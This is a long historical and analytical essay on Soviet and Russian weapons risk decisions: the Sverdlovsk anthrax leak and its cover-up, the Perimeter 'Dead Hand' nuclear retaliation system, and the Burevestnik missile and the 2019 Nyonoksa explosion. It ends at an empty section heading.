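The victims were mostly men in their thirties and forties from the factories south of the compound, along with pensioners, reservists and some residents of the two military compounds. Moscow was 1,400 kilometres away. According to Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk*, Alibek believed that the leak could have killed hundreds of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city. In April 1992 the Russian government promised better pensions to the families of the dead, but as of 2001, Wampler and Blanton report, the increases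 had apparently never arrived.

### What Moscow's leaders knew

The Defence Ministry learned the cause quickly. Scientific American reports that the night crew's leader told the compound's commander, General V. V. Mikhaylov, about the accident, and that Mikhaylov informed headquarters in Moscow, which told him to keep quiet. Alibek says that nobody alerted Moscow at first, but that officers reported Chernyshov's mistake as soon as people began to die. A week after the accident, Smirnov, the programme's military chief, flew in with a deputy health minister.

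The defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, seems to have followed. Alibek says he arrived two weeks after the leak. In January 1980 the CIA also reported that Ustinov and the health minister had come to Sverdlovsk, probably to oversee decontamination. Neither source describes what Ustinov told the rest of the Politburo, but his membership makes him the clearest link between the leak and the top of the Soviet leadership.

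Boris Yeltsin, the party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, told a newspaper in 1992, when he was president of Russia, that he had gone to see Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, and that Andropov had telephoned Ustinov and ordered him to scrap the production facilities. Yeltsin said he had believed this was done and later discovered that the laboratories had simply moved. He had good reason to say the military had deceived him, since he had been in charge of the region. Alibek says that Smirnov met Yeltsin daily during the crisis, but also that Ustinov had Yeltsin turned away when he demanded entry to the compound.

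Probably few Soviet leaders understood the risk of making biological weapons. Alibek thinks that many did not know the country was making them, and that party officials who did know understood how lethal the weapons were but not how dangerous they were to make. Even so, the evidence that leaders knew of the risk is much better for 1979 than for the decision to expand the programme in 1971, because at least one member of the ruling committee knew that a weapons plant had killed civilians in a Soviet city.

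### Why production moved instead of stopping

Party leaders suspended anthrax production at Sverdlovsk, and the army lobbied hard to restart it. According to Alibek, the site was at a disadvantage because Western governments were now watching it. Biopreparat saw an opportunity, since it looked like a civilian body and could hide the work better, and it had just shown that it could develop its own weapon. In 1981 Brezhnev signed a secret decree moving the equipment and materials to Stepnogorsk, a small Biopreparat site in the deserts of northern Kazakhstan. Alibek applied for a job there and was soon its director.

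Wampler and Blanton give the new plant's estimated capacity as 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days, and say that the strain Alibek developed there was three times as lethal as the one from Sverdlovsk.

A remote location made another leak less dangerous to the public, and some officials learned from the accident. Alibek recalls that in February 1981 Smirnov's successor toured a Biopreparat building at Omutninsk where the most dangerous rooms were sealed inside outer ones. When he joked that the army did not bother with so much glass, a senior party official replied that the Sverdlovsk accident might not have happened if it had.

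Honesty about accidents improved less, because the people running the building still had reason to conceal what went wrong. In March 1983 Alibek stepped into a puddle of concentrated tularemia culture in the same building. The building contained the leak, and he reported the spill to the KGB as minor, but then he fell ill. Fearing that his superiors would accuse him of hiding how serious it was, he told them he had a cold and treated himself with three times the usual dose of antibiotics.

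The 1981 decree shows that the Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme after the warning of the leak, but it is weaker evidence that fear of the United States overrode caution. Alibek remembers pressure for more biological weapons growing every month, which is consistent with an arms race, but he gives a detailed account only of two Soviet organisations competing for the work. By then the United States also had no anthrax plant for Moscow to match. The leadership seems to have worried more about exposure abroad than about the deaths.

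### What ended the programme

The programme grew through the 1980s and peaked late in the decade, according to Scientific American. Alibek says that Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, signed a five-year plan for it. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, a collection of Kremlin papers, considers Gorbachev's role before May 1990 unclear, so Alibek's claim needs caution.

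In December 1989, after Pasechnik's defection, Soviet officials discussed what to say about Sverdlovsk and decided to keep blaming natural causes. In its clash with Yazov the next month, the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that an investigation was under way and exchanging some information. Yazov objected that there had been no accident. He also argued that an exchange would contradict everything Moscow had said about having no biological weapons, so the earlier lies had become a reason to keep lying.

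Pasechnik gave Britain and the United States an insider's description of the whole programme, which the leak had not. A day after their joint protest in May 1990, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry sent Gorbachev an account of the programme that Hoffman calls very selective. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze still told the Americans that August, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts who visited the sites in January 1991 left more suspicious than they had arrived. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012) write in *The Soviet biological weapons program* that Gorbachev did try to end the programme, but the British and Americans never got clear evidence that he had succeeded.

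The Soviet Union then collapsed, leaving Stepnogorsk in an independent Kazakhstan and Yeltsin in charge of Russia. In February 1992 he admitted to President George Bush that an accident at a germ weapons plant had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. In April he decreed that Russia would keep to the treaty, and in May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible. He also ordered the offensive programme to stop.

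The order did not end the whole programme. Yeltsin complained that some of his experts had done all they could to keep the truth from him, and Scientific American reports that declassified material shows the military hid what was left of the programme from the civilian leadership. After Vladimir Putin came to power, officials went back to saying that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive. No foreign inspectors have entered the three Defence Ministry institutes that worked on the weapons, including the one at Compound 19, where satellite photographs show new buildings and what appear to be new ventilation units.

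## Did the Soviet Union hand nuclear retaliation to a machine?

The anthrax leak killed people in Sverdlovsk but did not weaken the leadership's control of the armed forces. Perimeter, in service since 1985, exists to launch nuclear missiles after an American attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off, so a fault could cause a launch that nobody in Moscow had ordered. According to the better evidence, Soviet officers considered a fully automatic system but rejected it, and the one they put into service left the last step to a few people in a bunker. Western writers often call Perimeter "Dead Hand" and describe it as a machine that would decide on its own to destroy the United States.

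### An attack with no time to answer

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly from one superpower to the other. One launched from a submarine offshore or a base in Western Europe arrives much sooner, possibly before anyone can reach the leader who has to approve a response. Soviet command was especially vulnerable because it depended on so few people. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Pavel Podvig's book on the Russian arsenal, losing the central command post and the top leaders could have prevented any retaliation.

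The Pershing II, an accurate American missile that popular accounts connect with Perimeter, may have made the last stages of the project more urgent, but it cannot have been the original reason for it. Work on Perimeter began in 1974, while NATO decided to deploy the missile only in 1979, and it arrived in West Germany in December 1983. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), a magazine article based on interviews with former Soviet officials, reports that Kremlin planners then expected only 10 to 15 minutes between the first radar warning and impact. *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* (Beudot), a student paper that relies heavily on David Hoffman's 2009 history *The Dead Hand*, puts the flight to Moscow at six minutes. Either figure leaves almost no time to wake a leader, explain the warning and get a decision.

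The threat from American submarines fits the dates better. They had carried nuclear missiles on patrol since 1960. According to Podvig's chapter, the early-warning satellites did not cover every possible launch site, so radar might give the first warning, when the missiles were already close. Still, the submarines' role in the decision is inferred from dates and flight times. Former officials described a broader fear of an American first strike and a specific weakness in Soviet communications.

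*Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, a doctoral thesis (Hines, 1995), reproduces an interview with A. S. Kalashnikov, a missile tester who sat on a Defence Ministry technical committee. He called communications the Soviet "Achilles' Heel". He had written a report for the General Staff comparing the two countries' command systems. By his count, the United States had eight command centres with absolute protection and the Soviet Union had none. A single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. Kalashnikov calculated that after an all-out strike only 2 per cent of the surviving silos would be able to launch their missiles. Research institutes belonging to the missile industry and the rocket forces estimated 6 and 10 per cent. The Soviet Union had more launchers than the United States, but this advantage meant little if launch orders could not reach them.

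In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published a Pentagon contractor's study based on Hines's interviews. They note that virtually all Soviet interviewees believed the United States was preparing a first strike, and that KGB reporting fed this fear in the early 1980s. American war plans did include an option to strike first if intelligence showed a Soviet attack was coming. By the late 1960s, Soviet political leaders were pressing the high command and the arms industry to make retaliation workable through hardened silos, better warning and rockets that could carry orders to the missiles.

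### How a launch order would reach the missiles

Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, uses the name Perimeter only for the command rockets, which he treats as one of several channels in a wider arrangement for retaliating without the leadership. Thompson, like most journalists, uses it for the whole arrangement.

The process starts with the Soviet leader, who as supreme commander can issue a "preliminary command" in a crisis or once the early-warning network has detected incoming missiles. This connects the links of the command network so that a launch order could pass along them. At about the same time, he can authorise the central or reserve command posts to retaliate without him. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993), a former American missile launch officer, adds that the activation message contains part of the codes that the General Staff normally withholds from lower ranks.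 At this point Moscow gives up some of its control, possibly before any bomb has fallen.

Sensors for ground tremors, radiation, light and air pressure then monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they register one, the equipment checks whether any link to the General Staff survives. Thompson reports that if a link survives and 15 minutes to an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, since someone in Moscow can presumably still order retaliation. If no link survives, authority to launch passes to the crew on duty.

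Podvig's chapter describes the broken link as the one to the supreme commander. The KGB cut that link in August 1991 when it isolated Gorbachev in Crimea. But losing contact would not have given a bunker crew the power to launch unless there had also been a nuclear explosion. Requiring several signs at once meant that neither a domestic coup nor a broken cable could give the crew that power on its own.

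The crew sits in a deep, spherical bunker. Beudot says it consists of three duty officers. Thompson suggests that the person in charge might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer. If the crew decides to retaliate, it fires the command rockets, which fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes and broadcast the launch order and its codes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their own crews. Submarines and bombers can probably receive the signal too.

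Soviet forces tested the chain on 13 November 1984. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and checked key details with American officials. According to his account, the General Staff sent the activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station passed a launch order to a command rocket, a converted SS-20 missile, at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and one of them flew from its silo to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and they looked like an ordinary test. The system entered service the following year.

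### The automatic version that commanders refused

Blair wrote in his article that the Soviet invention allowed thousands of warheads to launch automatically if the top commanders were dead. By his account, a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and machines handled the remaining steps. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but not impossible.

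Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the rocket forces who helped build the system, gave Thompson a different account. He said that Soviet designers produced several fully automatic systems before 1985 and that the high command rejected all of them. In the one that entered service, he said, people in the bunker "can—I would like to underline can—launch" if there have been explosions and all communications are lost. In Hoffman's history, too, the crew decides whether to launch.

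Podvig's chapter describes one of the rejected plans. The leader would switch the system on in advance, and the command rockets would launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. If the leader had switched it on because of a false alarm, a severed cable could have blocked the stop order and led to nuclear war. According to the chapter, planners abandoned the idea because they might not be able to stop the process once it had begun.

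Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff officer who described Brezhnev trembling during a nuclear exercise, gave a similar reason. He told Hines's project that the Soviet Union had explored automatic triggers but halted their development because it considered them "too dangerous and unreliable". Several other interviewees said that the automatic trigger was in place but that commanders would activate it only in a crisis. Hines reports that other Soviet generals regarded Danilevich as perhaps the most credible authority on General Staff thinking, which favours his account but does not disprove that of the other interviewees.

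The best evidence is an internal paper from 1985, the year Perimeter entered service, which *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) reproduced on Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. In it, Oleg Belyakov, the head of the Central Committee's department for the arms industry, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. Belyakov was well placed to know what the Soviet Union had built, and he would hardly have asked for a system it already had.

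In 2006 Podvig denied that Perimeter had any automatic response, but he was describing only the communication rockets. He now writes that the capability for automatic operation existed in the 1980s, although the Soviet Union did not use it. If he is right, the interviewees who remembered an automatic trigger and the officers who said the high command had refused one could both be telling the truth. Nobody outside the Soviet command can say whether a leader in a real crisis would have ordered automatic operation.

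### How much could the crew prevent?

Yarynich called the system a "last layer of sanity". He thought the officers might not launch, because launching would be pointless after half the world had been destroyed. Hoffman expected a well-drilled crew to press the button if the conditions on its short checklist were met. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

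Soviet officers sometimes hesitated. Podvig cites an episode from Yarynich's own book in which the rocket forces' command centre sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness, and the others recognised the error. According to Beudot, many officers who received launch orders in exercises tried to call headquarters to check them.

But those officers had working lines and somebody to ask, while a crew in a sealed bunker with dead lines would have little to go on except the instruments that had already indicated an attack. Perimeter also bypassed many of the people most likely to hesitate, because its command rockets transmit launch orders directly to the missiles. The Soviet Union had 1,398 intercontinental missile launchers in 1985, and the power to refuse to launch passed from the officers in charge of them to about three people.

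The crew's decision in the bunker was a safeguard, but probably a weak one. The leader's control of the switch mattered more, because the crew could do nothing without his preliminary command and authorisation. Podvig doubts it matters much whether an operator or a circuit turns the final key once all the conditions hold. He worries more about the earlier stage, when automated equipment assesses a warning and the leader may have only minutes to decide whether to issue the preliminary command. He argues that if people at that stage simply follow the machine, their presence may not matter either.

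### Did its builders mean to restrain Soviet leaders?

Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists" in Moscow. Yarynich agreed that it was meant to prevent a tragic mistake. A leader who expects to lose his missiles, or his own life, within minutes has a reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. If he knows that retaliation will follow whatever happens to him, he can switch the system on and wait. A false radar warning, such as one caused by a flock of geese, will not produce nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and instruments can confirm explosions at home much more easily than launches on another continent.

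The logic is sound, and the danger of false alarms was real. Beudot reports that the American warning system produced more than 100 errors in one eighteen-month period, and that the Soviet system also had a number of false alarms. Soviet designers took other precautions against a rash leader. Podvig's chapter describes an interlock that prevented the supreme commander from issuing a launch order until the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, he and the defence minister would both have had to order officers to generate the signal by hand.

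But Zheleznyakov's claim is a weak explanation of why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. It rests mainly on statements two former insiders made about 25 years later, and one of them had helped build the system and was proud of it. The earlier evidence, including Kalashnikov's report and the political leaders' demands in the 1960s, concerns missiles that could not receive an order. Belyakov's paper is about making Soviet strategic forces more effective, and its passage on automation does not discuss restraint.

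The Soviet Union also kept preparing for the hasty launch that Perimeter supposedly made unnecessary. According to Podvig's chapter, in the 1970s it began an extensive programme that would let it launch on warning, meaning after the enemy has fired but before the warheads arrive. Podvig's 2026 article describes retaliation after absorbing an attack as the main plan from the early 1970s, which fits Zheleznyakov's argument better. Even so, a leader who trusted Perimeter completely would have had little use for launch on warning.

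He also had reason not to trust it completely. Perimeter could carry an order to surviving missiles but could not make more of them survive. Warrior Maven's *This might be Russia's scariest doomsday weapon* quotes an interview in which Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the rocket forces, said that "when it works, we will have little left". A leader who believed that would still have been tempted to fire first. Turning the system on also had a drawback, because it released codes and prepared the network for a launch. Most likely, the builders wanted assured retaliation, and some of them also valued the calm it might bring.

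### The cost of secrecy

Like the hidden germ weapons, a secret Perimeter could not deter anyone. Knowing about it would have given American planners good reason to drop any hope of paralysing the Soviet arsenal by killing its leaders, but Moscow did not tell them. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the chief Soviet arms negotiator when the system was under development, told Thompson that he had never been informed of it. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, said he had never heard of it. The United States, by contrast, kept command aircraft in the air from 1961 to 1990 that could order missile launches if the ground posts were gone, and it told the Soviet Union about them.

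Thompson offers two reasons for the silence. The military feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and if its purpose was to calm Soviet leaders, only they needed to know about it. The second reason assumes that the theory of restraint is correct, so the secrecy cannot count as evidence for that theory. Ordinary military habit probably explains much of the secrecy, since the same army also hid its germ weapons from much of the government. Belyakov at least saw the problem with secrecy, because his proposal for an automatic system included notifying the adversary.

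If Soviet leaders feared a decapitation strike above all else, announcing Perimeter would have been an easy way to reduce the danger. They did not announce it, which suggests that they wanted to be able to strike back at least as much as they wanted to prevent the attack.

### Did rivalry override caution?

Perimeter meets only some of the conditions for override. The decision-makers knew of the danger, since Podvig's chapter and Danilevich both give it as the reason for rejecting full automation. Fear of an American attack clearly drove the project, and Perimeter, unlike the germ weapons, was a sensible response to the threat used to justify it.

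It is harder to show that Moscow passed over a safer option. The United States also built command rockets and had sensors that could detect nuclear explosions, but according to Thompson it never combined them into one system because it feared accidents. It relied on airborne crews instead. Blair writes that American commanders also had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with Washington and saw signs of nuclear explosions. That arrangement used less machinery but gave more people the power to launch, even in peacetime. Soviet leaders gave that power only to a small crew, and only in a crisis. A regime that distrusted its officers could see machinery as the more cautious choice.

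There is also little sign that the leadership ignored a warning. The closest thing to a warning was the mistaken preliminary command, and most of the officers who received it caught the error.

Moscow gave up some command control to assure retaliation, but it kept people in the launch process. The pressure to automate fully came from inside the state, from the party official who oversaw the arms industry. Former officials interviewed by Hines's project described that industry as powerful enough to deliver weapons the armed forces had not asked for, but the high command refused full automation and prevailed. The same fear of the United States motivated both the system the generals accepted and the one they rejected, which suggests that they limited the risk they would take to counter the American threat.

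### Perimeter today

The system outlived the Soviet Union, and Russian officials now talk about it. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the rocket forces, confirmed its existence in 2011, according to il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la "Mano Morta"*. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded Donald Trump on Telegram how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, and Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines into position.

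In September 2026 The Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, an exiled Russian investigative group, published a joint investigation of building work at a bunker linked to Dead Hand. The Sunday Times and Danwatch presented the work as a reactivation of the system, but the Dossier Center did not. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) summarises their evidence, which came from satellite images, soldiers' photographs and about 2.5 million documents. From 2018 the Russian military greatly enlarged Object 1335, a command bunker inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. The investigators calculated that the work used about 20,000 tonnes of steel. At least 24 underground chambers appear in the documents, and the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart.

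Podvig accepts that the construction took place but says Russia did not reactivate the system, because nobody had ever switched it off. A poster on the history of the military unit that runs the bunker supports his account. It dates the first proposals for a command post with "absolute" protection to 1975–1980 and the start of construction to 1982. Kalashnikov had complained that the Soviet Union had no such post, and he had designed two command centres to be built inside mountains.

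Experts disagree about why Russia spent so much on the bunker. *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* (Esina, 2026), a report in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, quotes the American arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks Russia is worried by growing American capabilities. Tom Røseth, of Norway's military academy, links the work to the bunker-busting bombs that the United States has used in Iran. Those strikes came in 2025, after the building work that the investigators documented between 2018 and 2024, so they cannot explain why construction started. Podvig regards a command post that can survive an attack as a normal part of running a nuclear force and sees no sign of paranoia.

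Russian officers have also written about the bunker's new equipment. Colonel Y. Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on combat duty in 2023 after years of trials. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who took part in the upgrade, wrote that the system can work "both in automated and in automatic mode". In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Khalin wrote that the site could technically carry out an automatic retaliatory strike. Podvig replies that this capability is not entirely new. If both men are right, the equipment does not rule out a launch without a human decision, and the safeguard is how Russian commanders choose to run it.

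## Why did Russia keep the Burevestnik missile after the Nyonoksa explosion?

Burevestnik is a nuclear-armed cruise missile with a small reactor in its engine. On 8 August 2019 an explosion near Nyonoksa, a village with a missile test range on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. According to the US government, they were recovering a Burevestnik that had crashed into the sea. That November Vladimir Putin told the victims' relatives at a televised ceremony that Russia would keep improving the weapons the five had worked on. Six years later Russia announced that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres.

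Putin clearly knew about the danger, whereas nobody has shown that Brezhnev did when he approved expanding the germ weapons programme in 1971. Putin's motive is harder to establish, because Russia could already retaliate against the United States without Burevestnik, and most independent analysts think the missile adds little.

### A jet engine with a reactor inside

An ordinary jet engine draws in air, compresses it, heats it by burning fuel and expels the hot gas to produce thrust. In a nuclear jet engine, a reactor heats the air instead. Walker explains the appeal in *Project Pluto*, a 2016 essay on an earlier American design. Splitting uranium releases around a million times as much energy as burning the same mass of chemical fuel, so the missile's range no longer depends on how much fuel it can carry.

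Russia has not published the design. Hecla and Kemp (2026), in *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, inferred it from Russian publicity videos. The two MIT researchers compared the missile with objects of known size in the factory footage, including a fire extinguisher and a pallet truck, and found it to be about 9.5 metres long with a wingspan of 5.6 metres. They put its speed at about 0.79 times the speed of sound by tracking puffs of exhaust between video frames.

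That speed almost rules out a ramjet, a simpler engine with no compressor, which many observers had assumed Russia was using. A ramjet works well only at supersonic speeds. To fly Burevestnik, it would need a reactor of more than 50 megawatts inside a fuselage about 85 centimetres wide. Hecla and Kemp think a turbojet is much more likely, with a reactor core about half a metre across that produces roughly 4.3 megawatts of heat in level flight. They expect the missile to last tens to hundreds of hours, because radiation and heat gradually damage its metal parts, electronics and lubricants.

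The same small size makes the missile spread radioactivity as it flies. A sealed loop of coolant between the reactor and the air would hold back most of the radioactive waste, but it would add weight, so the engine probably forces air straight through the hot fuel. Some of the waste then leaks into the exhaust, along with particles worn from the engine. The missile also cannot carry enough shielding to stop neutrons from escaping, and these make argon in the surrounding air radioactive.

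Hecla and Kemp could calculate only the radioactivity that the reactor's neutrons would create in the air. They estimate at least five terabecquerels (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays a second) for every megawatt-hour of flight. At their estimate of cruising power, a 15-hour flight would produce more than 300 terabecquerels. Almost all of it would be argon-41, which loses half its radioactivity every 1.8 hours, so little would remain a day later. Waste leaking from the fuel could be a longer-lasting problem, but its quantity depends on details of the reactor that Russia has kept secret.

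The end of a flight may be more dangerous than the exhaust. As TWZ's *Russia Admits Mysterious Missile Engine Explosion Involved A Nuclear 'Isotope Power Source'* (2019) points out, even a successful test ends with a reactor crashing into the ground or the sea. Russia can then leave the wreck there, where the fuel can contaminate its surroundings, or send a crew to recover a damaged reactor that may start up again.

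### Why the United States gave up Project Pluto

The United States studied a similar weapon. Project Pluto, which began in 1957, was meant to produce a missile that would fly low at about three times the speed of sound and drop nuclear bombs along its route. Engineers ran its unshielded reactors on a railway car in Nevada, and in 1964 one reactor produced 513 megawatts in a five-minute test. On 1 July that year the Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force cancelled the project.

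Accounts of the cancellation emphasise different reasons. Hecla and Kemp write that Congress saw no well-defined military purpose for nuclear propulsion and that the technology was not the obstacle. Chapman University's *Project Pluto* puts the arrival of reliable intercontinental ballistic missiles first, since they were faster and no defence could then stop them. It adds that the weapon seemed too provocative and might have had to fly low over American allies. Walker mentions the price, about 50 million dollars a missile at the time, and a fear that the Soviet Union would build its own version. He also notes that nobody found a satisfactory way to test the missile in flight.

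Edwin Lyman, a nuclear specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives more weight to the hazard. In *Russia's New Nukes Are Similar to a Risky Project the U.S. Abandoned*, a Scientific American interview published just after Putin unveiled Burevestnik, he said that the prospect of testing the similar U.S. missile had been too horrific even for the Air Force, whose standards for protecting the public were low.

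Ballistic missiles and the price would probably have been enough to end Project Pluto, and the danger made it easier to cancel. Pluto is therefore an imperfect example of caution, but it does show that a great power gave up a dangerous weapon during an arms race once it had a safer one for the same job. Russia already had safer weapons for that job when it began work on Burevestnik.

The Soviet Union had also held back. It flew a reactor aboard a modified Tu-95 bomber in 1961 to study shielding, but never built the nuclear-powered bomber it designed afterwards. Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, attributes the end of both countries' nuclear bomber projects to safety concerns. If so, Soviet leaders gave up nuclear-powered flight for safety reasons even though they feared the United States at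 least as much as Putin does.

### What happened on 8 August 2019

At about noon that day, two meters in Severodvinsk, a city east of the Nyonoksa range, registered a brief rise in radiation, and the city government published the readings online. The Defence Ministry announced that a liquid-fuelled engine had exploded during a test, killing two people and injuring four, and that radiation was normal. By late evening the city had taken its notice down. Photographs showed emergency workers in protective suits moving the injured to a helicopter, and the next day pharmacies in two nearby towns reported a rush for iodine tablets, which limit the body's absorption of radioactive iodine. Krzyzaniak (2019) reconstructed the following weeks day by day for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

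On 10 August Rosatom announced that five of its staff had died. Bugos (2019), in *U.S. Intel Sheds Light on Russian Explosion*, adds that two military personnel reportedly died, which would bring the total to seven. The newspaper Novaya Gazeta reported that two of the victims had died of radiation sickness, not their injuries. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin spokesman, denied knowing of any radiation poisoning.

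Official descriptions of the device also changed. Rosatom spoke of an "isotopic" power source attached to a rocket engine, which could have meant a nuclear battery of the kind used on spacecraft. The next day the scientific director of the victims' institute suggested they had been working on a miniature reactor. On 19 August Putin said that radiation near the site had not risen, although Russia's own weather agency had reported a rise six days earlier. On 21 August Peskov mentioned a "nuclear-propelled missile". At the end of the month the weather agency named four isotopes it had detected, which outside experts recognised as products of nuclear fission. A nuclear battery would not have produced them, so a reactor was almost certainly involved.

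Doctors at the regional hospital in Arkhangelsk told The Moscow Times anonymously that nobody had warned them that their patients were contaminated. Cheryl Rofer, an independent expert, found some details of the report dubious. But *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) cites the same newspaper as reporting that caesium-137, a fission product, was found in one local doctor. The workers in protective suits evidently knew of the risk, so if the report is right, ignorance alone does not explain the failure to warn the hospital.

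Russia also restricted what foreigners could learn. It hosts seven of the radiation monitors that an international organisation uses to detect nuclear tests, and five of them stopped sending data within five days of the explosion. Russian officials blamed technical faults, then argued that sharing the data was voluntary. Hecla and Kemp believe Russia deliberately switched off monitors along the expected path of the radiation. The timing makes that likely, though two stations had resumed by 20 August and later filled in missing data. When the International Atomic Energy Agency asked about the accident, Russia answered that the early notification convention agreed after the Chernobyl disaster did not apply because the site had no peaceful purpose.

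The official story lasted much less time than the Soviet claim about contaminated meat at Sverdlovsk. Analysts at the Middlebury Institute used satellite pictures and ship-tracking data to show that a Rosatom ship that carries nuclear cargo was at the scene, and within two weeks the Kremlin had partly confirmed their conclusion. Russian officials still did not explain what the crew had been doing.

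On 29 August the business channel CNBC reported an American intelligence assessment that the crew had been salvaging a missile from the seabed when an explosion on one of their vessels set off a reaction in the missile's reactor. In October Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, said instead that a nuclear reaction had caused the explosion. He added that the missile had been lying on the bed of the White Sea, close to a major population centre, since a failed test in early 2018, about a year and a half before the explosion. Hecla also thinks it possible that the reactor restarted as the crew hauled it up. Both American accounts describe a containment failure.

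The head of the research centre where the victims worked called them the elite of his institute. According to Reuters' *Russia Pays Tribute to Dead Nuclear Workers, Vows to Develop New Weapons* (2019), he said they had spent a year preparing carefully and had fought to control the situation. If that is true, inexperience or haste is a poor explanation for the accident, and the danger lay in the work itself.

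### How the programme continued

At the funeral four days after the explosion, Rosatom head Alexei Likhachev said the best tribute would be "our continued work on new models of weapons". The Moscow Times' *Putin Says 'Unparalleled' Weapons Tested at Deadly Nuclear Accident Site* (2019) quotes Putin telling the victims' families in November that possessing such technologies was the most reliable guarantee of peace.

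The missile had a poor record by then. American officials had told CNBC that all four tests between November 2017 and February 2018 ended in a crash. Hecla and Kemp count more than a dozen launches before 2020, two of which American intelligence considered partly successful.

After the accident, Russia moved testing to Novaya Zemlya, a remote Arctic archipelago, according to the Ukrainian outlet Focus. Russia had reportedly launched the missile there since at least 2017, so the move was a return to a safer site. Like the transfer of anthrax production to the Kazakh desert after the Sverdlovsk leak, it put fewer bystanders at risk but left the hazardous process largely unchanged.

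Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) reports that Putin claimed a successful test in October 2023. He offered no footage or technical details, and many Western experts were sceptical. The next claim has better evidence. On 26 October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, told Putin that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October. Norwegian officials confirmed that the missile had flown much further than before, without giving a distance. Gerasimov's figures imply an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, close to the speed that Hecla and Kemp derived from the videos. This makes the claim physically plausible but does not prove the distance. If the reactor did power the flight, the missile was the first nuclear-powered aircraft to fly.

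Putin said that Russia would now move towards deploying the missile, according to Reuters' *Russia tested new nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile* (2025). He also said that the armed forces still had to work out how to use it and build the infrastructure for it, according to the official transcript cited by the Arms Control Association. In August 2026, both Russian aircraft that track missile flights arrived on Novaya Zemlya. Thord Are Iversen, a Norwegian analyst, said this might mean a new test, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its "flying Chornobyl" Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). There appear to have been no reports of a launch or deployment by early October.

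### Russia's case for the missile

In his annual address in March 2018, Putin called Burevestnik "invincible" against any existing or future missile defence. The claim reflected a grievance over the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles so that both remained vulnerable to retaliation. The United States withdrew in 2002 and went on building defences, which it said were meant to stop missiles from countries such as Iran and North Korea. Lyman suggested that the withdrawal and the defences that followed might explain why Russia pursued the missile.

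Russia's worry about American missile defence is reasonable in principle, because a defence too small to stop its whole arsenal might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. Burevestnik could in theory evade such a defence by flying low, going around radars and arriving from an unexpected direction. Hecla and Kemp cite Russian media reports that work on the missile began in 2001, at about the time the United States was preparing to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

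Analysts doubt that the missile solves the problem. Hecla and Kemp find no design feature that would make it harder to spot than an ordinary cruise missile, and its size may make it easier to spot. Satellites could see its rocket boosters at launch, and because it flies slower than sound, defenders who find it can shoot it down. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis also argued in The Moscow Times (2025) that NATO aircraft could intercept it.

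The missile also duplicates what Russia already has. *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the missile does not fundamentally change Russia's ability to threaten American territory. CSIS argues that even Golden Dome, the large missile shield that the United States plans, would protect only selected places. Hecla and Kemp likewise report that experts do not expect Russia's ability to retaliate to collapse soon.

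The Burevestnik has some possible uses, though they are speculative. Russia could launch the missiles early in a crisis so that an attack on their bases would not destroy them. It could also use them for a delayed strike after its leadership was dead, a role similar to Perimeter's. But a nuclear-armed missile that might arrive hours or days after launch could frighten the other side into acting first, so it could either strengthen or weaken deterrence.

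### Prestige and the nuclear laboratories

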